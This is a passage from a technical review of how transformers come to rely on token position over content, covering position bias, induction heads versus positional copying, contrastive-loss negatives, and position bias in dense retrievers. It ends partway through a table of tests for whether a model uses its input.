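The last two columns of the table come from a version of the task in which Hoffmann and colleagues swapped the digit and the garment in each row of the image with probability one half, so the network could no longer find the digits by their location. They wanted to check whether networks failed because they had learned to ignore two fixed regions, in which case the swaps should have helped. But standard attention failed in all four runs, and even NormSoftmax took about eight times as long when it succeeded.

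Position had evidently been helping the network learn the content rule. With digits in fixed locations, it could learn to compare the top left with the bottom right without first working out which patches were digits. Removing positional information to prevent a shortcut may therefore also remove something the model needs to find the intended rule. The evidence is limited, because each method had only four runs and the researchers did not tune the softmax scaling for the new task. The swaps also made the task itself harder, since the network had to identify the digits before it could compare them.

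### What the architecture contributes

A transformer's design makes some positions easier to use than others before the data have any influence. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* shows how the causal mask favours the start of a sequence. If each of three tokens spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it, the third token's vector contains equal shares of all three after one layer. The second layer averages vectors that already contain the first token, so the first token's share rises to 61%, and a third layer raises it to 79%. The paper proves that, in a network made only of attention layers with bounded weights, this share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the tokens are.

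Relative encodings that favour nearby tokens work against this drift towards the beginning. With a penalty of m per token of distance, as in ALiBi, the most influential token after t layers is roughly t/(eᵐ − 1) places back. For m = 0.5, that is about 9 places after 6 layers and 18 after 12. Adding layers therefore moves the most influential token closer to the beginning, even when every layer favours recent tokens. Rotary encoding can produce a similar but weaker decay with distance.

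The paper also reports tests of small networks that had to find a matching item among eight and return its label. The correct item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training sequences, so the data did not favour any position. The researchers put the same item in two places and compared accuracy when one or the other was correct. Without positional encoding, the advantage of the first place over the last grew from about 8 percentage points with two layers to 11 with six. With rotary encoding, it grew from about zero to 4 points.

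Those networks had no residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are standard in real transformers. When the researchers included them, the bias no longer increased steadily with depth. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difference. Residual connections let each token keep some of its own vector, which strengthens the influence of recent tokens on the next prediction. The paper proves that the first token comes to dominate only if the sum of the attention layers' contributions grows without limit as depth increases.

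In real models of finite depth, early and recent tokens often have more influence than those in the middle, which gives a U-shaped profile. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, Herasimchyk and colleagues' calculation had an average error of 0.09, measured as a distance between profiles, compared with 0.62 when they left out residual connections. Both theories track influence by multiplying attention matrices. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) points out that such products show how information is routed, but not how much a token affects the prediction. It is therefore important that Herasimchyk and colleagues checked theirs against the effects of blanking out tokens and against gradients.

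According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), the first and last tokens already have an advantage at initialisation. A rule that depends on the content of a middle token may therefore receive a weaker gradient from the first training step. This bias could make some shortcuts easier to learn than others, but a positional shortcut also requires position to predict the answer in the training data.

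The choice of encoding also determines which positional rules a single head can learn. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that one head without positional encoding cannot learn to always attend to the previous token. Two identical tokens have identical keys, so they receive equal attention weight and neither can get more than half. Several layers with a causal mask can overcome this limit, but a single rotary head can learn the rule directly.

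### The initial size of position vectors

When position vectors are learned, their starting size can determine which solution the network finds. Ito, Cocchi and colleagues tested this in *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization* (2024), using a four-by-four puzzle similar to Sudoku, in which each of four symbols may appear only once in every row and column. They gave the grid to a transformer as a list of 16 tokens, so the model had to learn from the puzzles which positions shared a row or column. They drew the initial position vectors from a normal distribution, varied only its scale, σ, and trained 15 networks at each setting.

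All these networks fitted the training puzzles, but average accuracy on new puzzles was 96% for σ = 0.2, 89% for the default of 1.0, and 38% for 2.0. Networks that started with small vectors learned vectors that closely matched the grid's layout. Large random vectors already gave each position a distinct label unrelated to the grid, and the networks could fit the training set without changing them much. Ito and colleagues interpret this as memorisation, in line with earlier theory on simpler networks.

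This measurement shows that the training loss may not indicate whether a network has learned a useful positional structure or an arbitrary one. Because the task requires position, the measurement does not show that large position vectors make a model ignore content. Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that this is also a risk, since making position vectors large relative to token embeddings is much like increasing the scale of a shortcut feature.

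### Positional processing in a single rotary head

Rotary encoding has no position vectors to initialise, but training can still distribute positional processing very unevenly across attention heads. In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers to find two trigger words in a sequence and report the distance between them, which requires both content and position. Models with rotary encoding learned the task faster and more accurately than models with the other five schemes tested. When the researchers switched off attention heads one at a time, removing one head in the first layer cut accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head had almost no effect. They call this the "single-head deposit pattern". It did not appear in a model without positional encoding, or when the rotary model had to count trigger words regardless of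 position.

Gu and colleagues also prove, under idealised assumptions about early training, that a small initial advantage for one head grows exponentially as gradients pass back through the layers. Once that head has learned the positional part of the task, there is little benefit in the others learning it too. Consistent with this, accuracy stayed close to its best when only one or two heads had rotary encoding. Adding absolute position vectors spread positional processing more evenly across heads in the first layer, but it was still concentrated in deeper layers.

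Multi-head latent attention, a design from the AI company DeepSeek, removed the pattern, and no single head was indispensable. Each head calculates part of its attention score with rotation and part without, so it can compare content without involving position. Accuracy fell slightly on the distance task, from 92.6% to 88.3%, but rose on the counting task from 69.4% to 97.4%. A model with no positional encoding scored 77.7% on counting, so rotary encoding seems to have hurt performance where position was irrelevant, although Gu and colleagues describe the rotary model's result on that task as strong. The new design also adds weight matrices, and the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from them.

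## Copying a token by its location or by its content

Cui and colleagues found that the amount of training data can determine whether attention relies on position or meaning. Kawata and colleagues proved that the variety of the training sequences can also determine this in a copying task, even with unlimited data. They studied a small transformer that can find the right token either by its location or with an induction head, and derived a measure of how varied the sequences need to be.

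### How an induction head works

An induction head makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that this rule applies to any pair of tokens, so it can work on sequences unlike the training data, as long as patterns from early in the text continue later.

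The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the text contains A B and later A again. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the vector at B also records that B follows A. In the later layer, the induction head uses the second A as its query, matches it to this record and outputs B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that without the first step, B and the second A would share no information. The previous-token head works by position, so even this content rule depends on positional information.

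Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a one-layer transformer can do the task only if its size (heads × embedding length × bits of precision) grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. In their proof, a sequence contains k random bits, and the repeated token comes directly before one of them. In one layer, the bits contribute to the final output through a weighted average that is the same whichever bit the repeated token precedes, so that average would have to store all k bits. With two layers, the required size grows only with the logarithm of the length.

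*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes et al., 2023) found a similar gap in training. Within each sequence, each trigger token always preceded the same output token, but that output token changed from one sequence to the next. A two-layer model predicted repeated outputs with over 99% accuracy, and a one-layer model reached about 55%.

Induction heads are common in language models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. The usual test feeds the model a random sequence twice and measures how much each head attends to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. With a sequence of 50 tokens, that token is always 49 places back, so a head that always looked back 49 places would also get a perfect score. A model is unlikely to learn such a head from ordinary text, but it might from data that repeats with a fixed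 period. Testing at several sequence lengths distinguishes the two kinds of head.

Induction heads also form only if copying helps the model predict its training data. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models on web text and varied how often pairs of adjacent tokens recurred. No induction heads formed when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30% of the training passages contained a repeated pair.

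### The trigger-output task

Kawata and colleagues reduced the task of Bietti and colleagues to a single repetition. Each input consists of ℓ₁ filler tokens, a trigger, the answer, ℓ₂ more filler tokens and the same trigger again. Its length is therefore T = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + 3, and the answer is at position ℓ₁ + 2. The researchers drew fillers and answers at random from the same set of ordinary tokens, and triggers from a separate set.

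In training, both stretches of filler have the same length ℓ, which may differ between sequences. Then T = 2ℓ + 3, and copying the token at position (T + 1)/2 = ℓ + 2 works as well as an induction head.

In a test sequence with ℓ₁ = 1 and ℓ₂ = 5, the answer is the third of nine tokens, but the positional rule copies the fifth. Kawata and colleagues count a model as generalising only if it answers correctly for every combination of ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ that fits within the maximum length.

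### The attention matrix after one gradient step

Their theory covers a single attention layer, which could not normally learn an induction head, so they supply the previous-token step by hand. Each input vector records a token's position, its identity and the identity of the token before it. It is the sum of three vectors: p_t for "this is position t", c_w for "this token is w" and b_w for "this token follows w". Each of the three has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere.

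The score between the second trigger and an earlier token depends on a matrix W, the combined query and key weights. W starts at zero, so all tokens initially get equal attention. Training then takes one large gradient step on the value weights and one on W. Because the answer always appears in the input, the step on the value weights makes each input token weak evidence that the output is that token. The step on W raises the scores of positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3, which carry information about the answer. The answer is at ℓ + 2, and the vector at ℓ + 3 contains it as the preceding token.

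For a single trigger w and a single length ℓ, the result is approximately

W ∝ (1/T) (p_{ℓ+2} + p_{ℓ+3} + b_w)(p_T + c_w)ᵀ

Multiplying this out gives, among others,

- a positional term, (1/T)(p_{ℓ+2} + p_{ℓ+3}) p_Tᵀ, which makes a query at position T attend to positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3, whatever tokens are there
- an induction term, (1/T) b_w c_wᵀ, which makes the trigger w attend to any token that follows w

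The layer therefore learns both rules from the same examples. On the test sequence with ℓ₁ = 1 and ℓ₂ = 5, the positional term raises the scores of positions 5 and 6, and the induction term raises the score of position 3. Softmax then gives most of the attention to whichever of these positions score highest. The product also contains two cross terms, which Kawata and colleagues omit from this simplified explanation but include in their proofs.

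When ℓ varies between training sequences, W is an average over the lengths. The positional term splits into a separate link for each length, such as 9 → 5 for ℓ = 3 and 11 → 6 for ℓ = 4. Only sequences of length ℓ strengthen the link for that length, so if they make up a share q_ℓ of the sequences, the link has strength q_ℓ/T. The induction term is the same for every ℓ, so all the sequences strengthen it, and its strength is Σ q_ℓ/T.

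Adding more triggers makes the content rule harder to learn, because each trigger needs its own induction link, while all triggers share the same positional links. With N_trg equally common triggers, each induction link has only 1/N_trg of the total strength.

The following strengths come from these formulas, for two triggers and without the cross terms.

| Training lengths | Strongest positional link | Induction link for each trigger |
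|---|---|---|
| ℓ = 3 only | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| ℓ uniform from 3 to 8 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

Varying the length cuts the strongest positional link to a sixth. The induction link falls by only about a third, because longer sequences produce smaller gradients. Kawata and colleagues trained models in both settings and plotted W. The link from position 9 to position 5 was much stronger than the induction links when ℓ was always 3, but the induction links dominated when lengths ranged from 3 to 8.

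### The max-sum ratio

The max-sum ratio compares the strongest positional link with the combined strength of the induction links:

R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ)

The definition uses ℓ instead of T because the two are roughly proportional. If every sequence has ℓ = 3, R is 1, its highest possible value. If ℓ is uniform from 3 to 8, all the q_ℓ are equal and cancel, which leaves

R = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 0.27

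Kawata and colleagues prove that R has two thresholds, both of order 1/N_trg. The trained model copies the right token for every combination of ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ when R is below the lower threshold, and fails on at least some combinations when R is above the upper one. The result holds for infinite data, so collecting more sequences of the same kind cannot fix a low-diversity training set.

It also holds for finite data, if there are enough sequences. The proof requires more sequences when lengths vary, because the model sees fewer examples of each length. By the paper's formula, drawing ℓ uniformly from 3 to 8 instead of fixing it at 3 multiplies the number of sequences sufficient for the value weights by about 16, ignoring logarithmic factors. Fewer may be enough in practice.

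The theorem shows how the thresholds scale but does not predict their actual values well. Even for one trigger, the inequalities in the proof guarantee success only when the ratio R is below roughly 0.03. Some of the trained one-layer models succeeded even though every training set in those experiments had a ratio of at least 0.16.

The learned content rule is also narrower than an induction head's general rule, because W stores a separate link for each trigger in the training data. Bietti and colleagues found similar behavior in a two-layer model, where the induction head responded only to the training triggers if these stayed the same throughout training, but to any repeated token if each sequence had its own randomly chosen triggers. A model that passes the test of Kawata and colleagues can therefore handle new arrangements of familiar triggers, but not necessarily new triggers. The penalty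 for having many triggers may partly reflect this separate storage, and a network that learned to match any two identical tokens might avoid that penalty.

### Longer sequences and the cheapest mix of lengths

Widening the range of lengths lowers R slowly if the range includes very short sequences. Each length counts in proportion to 1/ℓ, because attention starts out equal and the answer makes up a larger share of a short sequence. The shortest sequences therefore create the strongest positional links. With a uniform distribution, lowering R to 0.1 takes 12,367 different lengths if the range starts at ℓ = 1, but only 17 (from 10 to 26) if it starts at ℓ = 10.

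More generally, a range of lengths that starts at 1 has to grow exponentially with the number of triggers. If the shortest length is proportional to the number of triggers, the range needs to grow only linearly. Long sequences still need some variety in length, because R is never lower than one divided by the number of different lengths. Six lengths from 20 to 25 give an R of 0.19, compared with 0.27 for six lengths from 3 to 8, and the lower limit for any six lengths is about 0.17.

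Longer sequences also cost more to process, since attention compares every token with every other and the cost grows with the square of the length. Kawata and colleagues therefore looked for the distribution with the lowest average cost, Σ q_ℓ ℓ², that keeps R at or below 1/N_trg. The solution uses the lengths from 1 to N_trg, with probabilities proportional to length:

q_ℓ = ℓ / (1 + 2 + … + N_trg)

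For four triggers, lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Then q_ℓ/ℓ is 0.1 for every length, so all four lengths create equally strong positional links, and R is 1/4. The average squared length is 10. Among uniform distributions that keep R at or below 1/4, the one with the lowest average squared length runs from 3 to 10, and its average is 47.5.

This is more a guide to the shape of a good distribution than a recipe. It treats 1/N_trg as the exact threshold, although the theorem gives only its order of magnitude. It counts the compute used for each sequence but not how many sequences training needs. Kawata and colleagues also note that another objective could have a different solution. Their proofs assume that ℓ is at least 4, so they don't cover the lengths from 1 to 3 used here or the training set with ℓ = 3.

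### Experiments with one and three layers

Kawata and colleagues first tested the one-layer model from the theory. They trained it on 8,192 sequences with ℓ drawn uniformly from a range, and repeated this for every range between 3 and 15. They then tested each trained model on 1,024 sequences with unequal stretches of filler. Each test sequence matched a total length from training, so the test separated the effect of moving the trigger from the problem of handling longer inputs.

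Accuracy on these sequences tended to rise with the maximum length. With more triggers, the models needed a wider range to succeed, as the theory predicts.

The errors were also informative. Suppose the training lengths run from 3 to 8 and a test sequence has ℓ₁ = 2 and ℓ₂ = 10, so the input has 15 tokens and the answer is the fourth. Two wrong outputs are characteristic of positional rules:

- **The midpoint.** The model copies the eighth token, which would be the answer if the two stretches were equal. This error was more frequent when the range of training lengths was narrow.
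- **The leftmost training position.** The model copies the fifth token, where the answer stood in the shortest training sequences, regardless of the length of the input. The theory predicts this error mainly when there are few triggers.

One of the cross terms can explain the leftmost error. It links the identity of the trigger directly to the positions where answers appeared in training, and this link is strongest for the shortest length. Both errors became rarer as the maximum length increased. The measured rates slightly overestimate positional copying, because the token at the midpoint or the leftmost position sometimes happens to be the right answer.

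The second experiment was closer to ordinary training. It used a three-layer transformer with separate query and key weights, feed-forward networks and residual connections. All the weights were trained at the same time, using the AdamW optimiser. The input no longer included the preceding token, so the model had to learn to retrieve it. The training set had 32,768 sequences with a single trigger, minimum lengths from 4 to 20 and maximum lengths up to 40.

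More varied lengths again improved accuracy on unequal stretches and reduced both positional errors, but the transition was less sharp. This is the best evidence that the remedy works beyond the simplified model. The experiment used only one trigger, so it did not test the effect of the number of triggers. The researchers stopped training once accuracy on sequences like the training data exceeded 90%, so longer training might have changed which rule the model used.

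### Limits of the theory

The proofs apply to a one-layer model with absolute positions, trained with one gradient step for each set of weights. The researchers also supplied the previous-token step, which probably makes the content rule easier to learn than in an ordinary network. Bietti and colleagues found that two-layer models learn the output weights first, then the induction head's attention, and the previous-token head last. A positional shortcut needs only one attention layer, so its head start over the content rule may be larger in ordinary training than the theory suggests.

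Absolute positions can also make the previous-token step unreliable late in a sequence. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens. With absolute encoding, the first layer mostly failed to attend to the previous token after position 128. With a simplified relative encoding, it learned over 90% of the desired links. Their analysis of a single gradient step offers an explanation, which is that absolute encoding requires the model to learn a separate link for each position t. The strength of that link is proportional to 1/t and also depends on how often the first trigger comes just before position t.

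This could limit the benefit of longer training sequences. They weaken the positional shortcut, but with absolute encoding they also include late positions where the previous-token head is hard to learn. The three-layer experiment suggests the problem is manageable for sequences of up to 83 tokens, but Kawata and colleagues did not examine how it grows with length.

They leave relative encodings to future work. Switching to one would not remove the shortcut when all training inputs have the same length, because the answer would always be ℓ + 1 places before the second trigger, and a head could learn that distance and ignore the tokens. Varying the length should weaken this shortcut too, since the distance changes with ℓ, but neither the theorem nor these experiments cover that case. A later section covers how well different encodings handle longer inputs.

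### Mixed retrieval in large language models

Large language models also combine position and content when they retrieve information from a prompt. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" A model could answer by identifying that "pie" is in the second clause and then retrieving the name from the second clause. It could also retrieve the name that goes with "pie", or use a direct pointer to "Ann" that it had formed earlier in the text.

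To separate these mechanisms, the researchers ran a model on two prompts and replaced its internal vector at the last token of one prompt with the corresponding vector from the other. They designed the prompts so that each mechanism would produce a different answer. In a 2-billion-parameter model with 20 clauses, position determined the answer when the relevant clause was near the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, the models relied more on the other two mechanisms. Position accounted for only about 20% of the answers there, and many of the others came from neighbouring clauses. A model combining all three mechanisms matched the real next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

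The model first uses the content of the question to work out which clause it needs, and the method still works if the clauses change places, so this use of position is not a positional shortcut. It does show that trained models can learn more than one rule. In the one-layer model of Kawata and colleagues, W also contains both rules, and the training data determine which is stronger.

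## Contrastive training and the choice of negatives

In contrastive training, a model learns to pick the matching item (the positive) out of a set that also contains non-matching ones (the negatives). The researcher chooses where the negatives come from, and this choice can determine whether position solves the task completely or is useless, even when the model and the text stay the same.

### The InfoNCE loss

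The standard contrastive loss, InfoNCE, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018). A network summarises a sequence up to some point in a context vector c. It then has to recognise the vector x⁺ that belongs a few steps later among N candidates. If s(c, x) is the score it gives to a candidate x, the loss is the average of

L = −ln [ exp s(c, x⁺) / Σⱼ exp s(c, xⱼ) ]

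where the sum runs over all N candidates. This is ordinary cross-entropy with the candidates as the options, so a model that cannot distinguish them has a loss of ln N. The best possible score, van den Oord and colleagues show, is ln [p(x|c) / p(x)] plus a constant. Here p(x|c) is how likely the candidate is as a continuation of the context, and p(x) is how likely it is among the negatives. Any property that is commoner in positives than in negatives therefore helps, whether or not the researcher wants the model to learn it.

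When all the candidates come from the same sequence, a model can identify the positive by its position alone. Suppose the context ends at position 2, the target is at position 4, and the candidates are the vectors at positions 1 to 4. A model that gives the candidate at position 4 a score of 5 and the others a score of 0 assigns the positive a probability of e⁵/(e⁵ + 3) = 0.98. Its loss is 0.02 nats, compared with ln 4 = 1.39 for guessing, even though the model ignores the content of the candidates.

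Now suppose the four candidates are all at position 4, but in four different sequences. The same model gives each a score of 5, so the positive gets a probability of 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. In general, if the batch contains B sequences and the negatives share the positive's position, a model that uses only position cannot get the loss below ln B. The limit also holds if the pool includes other positions, because the model still cannot distinguish between the B candidates at the correct position.

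Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Conditional Contrastive Learning*. If the negatives have the same value of some variable Z as the positive, then ln N − L is a lower bound on the mutual information between context and target given Z. When Z is position, this is the same kind of conditional mutual information that measures the input's contribution in ordinary cross-entropy training.

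### Two shortcuts in one language model

Moon and colleagues tried both kinds of negatives in the experiment that produced the "content-free position encoder". Their language model had 125 million parameters and two blocks of six layers each. The second block learned to predict the next token from the first block's output, but no gradient passed back to the first block. The first block and the token embeddings learned only from an auxiliary loss, so the next-token loss could not correct them if they discarded information the second block needed.

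With negatives from the same 4,096-token sequence, the contrastive loss fell to about 0.09 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the right candidate. The final prediction loss stalled near 7.25. Guessing uniformly over the model's 32,000-token vocabulary would give a loss of 10.4, so the second block had probably learned little more than how common each token is. The researchers stopped the run at step 4,000 of 5,100.

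Moon and colleagues then took negatives from the same position in other sequences and added a next-token loss to the first block. A model using only position could now get the contrastive loss no lower than ln B, about 2.8 nats, which implies a batch of about 16 sequences. But the loss still fell to about 0.5. They attribute this to a second shortcut, document identity. The model can use position to find the right place and coarse features of the document to find the right sequence. If only one of the 16 sequences is about baking, the topic is enough to identify its later vector without predicting what comes next. The causal mask probably makes this easier, because the later vector can draw on all the tokens that the context vector summarises.

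The table shows the loss on held-out text for each way of training the first block. Ordinary training of the whole network reached 2.771.

| Auxiliary loss for the first block | Final loss (nats) | Gap to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, same-sequence negatives | 7.33 | 4.56 |
| Next-token and contrastive, same-position negatives | 2.925 | 0.154 |
| Next-token, feed-forward head | 2.816 | 0.046 |
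| Next-token, transformer head | 2.799 | 0.028 |
| Next two tokens, transformer head | 2.788 | 0.017 |

The next-token loss prevented a second collapse, but the model did worse with the added contrastive loss than with next-token prediction alone. Its gap was 0.154 nats, larger than the 0.132 nats the researchers measured after cutting the network into four blocks with feed-forward heads.

The evidence for the document shortcut is less direct than the evidence for the positional one. A contrastive loss below ln B shows that the block used something besides position, but predicting the coming text would also lower the loss. The worse final loss suggests that the block learned something of little use for prediction. Negatives from the same document would have tested the explanation directly, but Moon and colleagues report no such run. They also changed both the negatives and the added next-token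 loss at the same time.

Each result comes from a single seed, and the contrastive runs used only the 125-million-parameter model with one split. Two runs with identical settings differed by about 0.0025 nats, so noise of that size cannot explain a difference of 0.126. Whether larger models behave the same way is unknown.

Removing both cues at once is difficult because a sequence has only one vector at each position, so no other vector in the batch shares both the positive's sequence and its position. A researcher would have to construct such negatives, for example by cutting two passages from one long document and starting both at position 1. Moon and colleagues suggest that a scheme controlling both cues might make contrastive losses workable for language models, but they did not design one.

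### Position bias in dense retrievers

A dense retriever is a search system that turns each query and each document into a single vector and returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Retrievers commonly train with InfoNCE, a contrastive loss, using the relevant document as the positive and documents for other queries as the negatives. Position alone cannot identify the positive, because every document has a beginning, a middle and an end. But if the relevant passage always comes first in the training documents, the model can learn to represent only the opening of each document and still identify the positive.

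Most current retrievers favour early text. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, tested ten retrievers on 310 datasets in ten languages, comparing documents of similar length. Most were worse at finding information late in a document, and the problem grew with document length. One model, NV-Embed-v2, favoured late text instead.

Earlier work had suggested that the training data causes the preference for early text. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that Coelho and colleagues found the preference arises during contrastive pretraining and grows when the model trains on MS MARCO, a widely used search dataset in which relevant passages cluster near the beginning of documents. These observations could not separate the effects of data and architecture, because nobody had varied the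 position of the evidence while keeping everything else the same.

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, divided Wikipedia articles into thirds and used a language model to write questions answerable from only one third. Three rerankers, slower models that read a question and a text together, then scored each third. They kept a question only if all three rerankers gave the intended third the highest score by a clear margin, which left 481,236 of 2.9 million questions. About 70% of these concerned the beginning of an article, so they resampled to get four training sets of about 40,900 examples with the same mix of document lengths. In three sets, the evidence was always at the beginning, always in the middle or always at the end. In the fourth, it was equally common in each third.

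Eight models were trained on each set, with 110 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Some used bidirectional attention and others used a causal mask. The models had absolute, rotary, ALiBi or no positional encoding. With 256 documents in a batch, a rule that ignored content could not have achieved a loss below ln 256 ≈ 5.5 nats.

Yu and colleagues treat position bias as a shortcut that the model learns when position and relevance go together in the training data. This led them to four predictions:

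- Reversing the link between position and relevance should reverse the bias.
- Spreading the evidence evenly should flatten the bias without lowering average performance much.
- The preference should be visible in the vectors themselves, as well as in the search results.
- The training data should override any preference the model had before.

The next table shows results for Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over three independent draws of the training data. The scores are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right document is nearer the top of the first ten results. Sensitivity is one minus the ratio of the worst score to the best across six ranges of answer position. The table shows three of these ranges.

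| Evidence in training | Answer in characters 0–100 | 200–300 | Beyond 500 | Mean | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.688 | 0.574 | 0.399 | 0.549 | 0.420 |
| Middle | 0.549 | 0.717 | 0.514 | 0.628 | 0.282 |
| End | 0.402 | 0.497 | 0.704 | 0.547 | 0.429 |
| Even | 0.615 | 0.659 | 0.630 | 0.648 | 0.088 |

Moving the training evidence from the beginning to the end reversed the bias, and all eight models followed the same pattern. The researchers then moved the same passage around within the same document to check that the cause was position and not the kind of content found at each place. This changed the score by up to 37.7 points out of 100 for a ModernBERT-base trained with evidence at the beginning, and by 0.7 points for the version trained with evidence spread evenly.

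Even placement reduced sensitivity by 56–87% across the benchmarks, compared with the worst of the three skewed training sets. The begin-trained models are a more realistic baseline, since real training data tend to favour early text. Compared with those models, even placement reduced sensitivity on the short-passage benchmark by 52–87%. It also gave the highest average performance of the four training sets on that benchmark for five models, and came within 0.007 of the highest for the other three.

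The results for the vectors were less uniform. Yu and colleagues placed the relevant passage at ten positions in a document and measured how similar the document's vector was to the query's. In five models, similarity clearly peaked where the training evidence had been. With GPT-2, similarity was highest when the passage came last, whichever of the three skewed sets it was trained on, although its search results followed the training data. The fourth prediction held for search results in every model, but some of the vectors kept an older position bias.

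The bias also carried over to new settings. Qwen3-0.6B models trained only on English kept their preferences in six other languages and on human-written Korean questions. When a language model answered questions from the top search result, its word-overlap score with the begin-trained retriever was 52.3 for answers in the first 100 characters but 28.9 for those beyond 500. With the evenly trained retriever, the scores were 47.5 and 45.4. But the training questions were all synthetic, and the researchers avoided hard negatives, which are documents chosen because they closely resemble the positive. Many real retrievers train on hard negatives.

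On three standard benchmarks, the begin-trained models averaged 0.393 and the evenly trained ones 0.345, so a researcher who chose a retriever by its average score would have picked the one with the shortcut. The begin-trained models had their largest advantage on FEVER, where most of the evidence comes early. The evenly trained models did better on SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out.

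### Data and architecture

In these experiments, the same architecture can favour the beginning, the middle or the end, so it does not determine the direction of the bias, but it does affect whether the model can learn a bias at all. When Yu and colleagues froze BERT's position vectors at zero, the begin-trained and end-trained versions no longer favoured opposite ends, and retrieval still worked. TinyLlama without positional encoding still learned the bias, probably because it has a causal mask, which supplies position information and which BERT lacks. The BERT test also covered only short documents.

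Many retrievers take the document's vector from a single token. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) links their preference for early text to that token's attention, which is concentrated near the start of the document. The paper proposes dividing the document into equal stretches and giving each the same total attention, which requires no retraining.

In *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026) found that a partial correction usually works better than a full one. With the retriever BGE-M3, applying half the correction in the last half of the layers raised the score for late evidence from 71.9 to 75.5 and lowered it for early evidence from 88.8 to 86.6. The full correction in the same layers lowered the early score to 77.3. On the multilingual benchmark of Zeng and colleagues, the partial correction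 reduced sensitivity by up to 43%.

This shows that attention helps produce the bias in a trained retriever, but not where the bias came from, because training also produces the attention pattern. The result is consistent with the findings of Yu and colleagues, since training data can lead a model to favour early text by shaping its attention. The correction is useful when retraining is too expensive, but its 43% reduction is not directly comparable with those from even placement, which start from different models.

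### Controlling one cue can expose another

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem that helps to explain why same-position negatives stopped one shortcut but allowed the next. Under idealised assumptions, if the positive and all the negatives share certain features, every encoder that minimises InfoNCE ignores those features. The encoder has to distinguish the candidates by other features, but the theorem does not guarantee that these will be the ones the researcher wants. In the paper's experiments on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, harder negatives made the encoder represent shape and texture better but colour worse. A lower contrastive loss went with better recognition of colour and worse recognition of the other two, so the loss was a poor guide to what the encoder had learned.

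In the speech experiments of the original InfoNCE paper (van den Oord et al.), the choice of negatives affected how well a simple classifier could identify speech sounds from the learned vectors. Accuracy was 65.2% when all negatives came from the same recording as the positive, 64.6% when they came only from other recordings of the same speaker, and 57.3% when they came only from other recordings of a mixture of speakers. The most likely explanation is that, with mixed speakers, the model could find the positive partly by recognising the speaker's voice.

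Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, found the same problem in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze. Their model had to match an earlier state of a game with a later one, and the negatives came from other games. Each game had its own maze, so the model reached nearly 100% accuracy by recognising the walls, but the distances between its vectors were only weakly related to the number of moves between states. Adding negatives from the same game made the walls useless as a cue, and the vectors then reflected progress through the puzzle much better.

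Drawing negatives from the same sequence solved the problem in both speech and Sokoban, but it gave Moon and colleagues' language model its positional shortcut. It was safe for speech because the convolutional encoder did not supply absolute position as a transformer does, and for Sokoban because the researchers wanted the model to learn the order of events. So no choice of negatives is safe for every model and task, which also matters for brain-to-text decoders that train contrastively.

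A cue can remain in the vectors even when it no longer helps reduce the loss. When Tsai and colleagues drew negatives from the same speaker, accuracy at identifying the speaker from the vectors fell from 93.4% to 71.2%, which is still far above chance for 251 speakers. Accuracy on speech sounds rose slightly, from 63.6% to 64.3%.

Yu and colleagues did not report a new shortcut after they balanced position. But *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* describes work by Fayyaz and colleagues showing that retrievers also favour short documents, repeated names and literal word matches. Yu and colleagues limited the length cue by putting documents of similar length in each batch. Their balanced training set did not specifically address the other two cues, so a retriever that is insensitive to position may still rely on them.

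## Tests of whether a model uses its input

A model that ignores a working sensor can have the same loss as a model whose sensor is broken. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the input or the positions and measure the effect on the score. Five tests are common, and they measure different things.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-only baseline | A new model trains without the input | Positions and targets | How much position is worth in this dataset |
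| Masking | A placeholder replaces the input at test time | Trained weights and positions | How well the trained model does from position alone |
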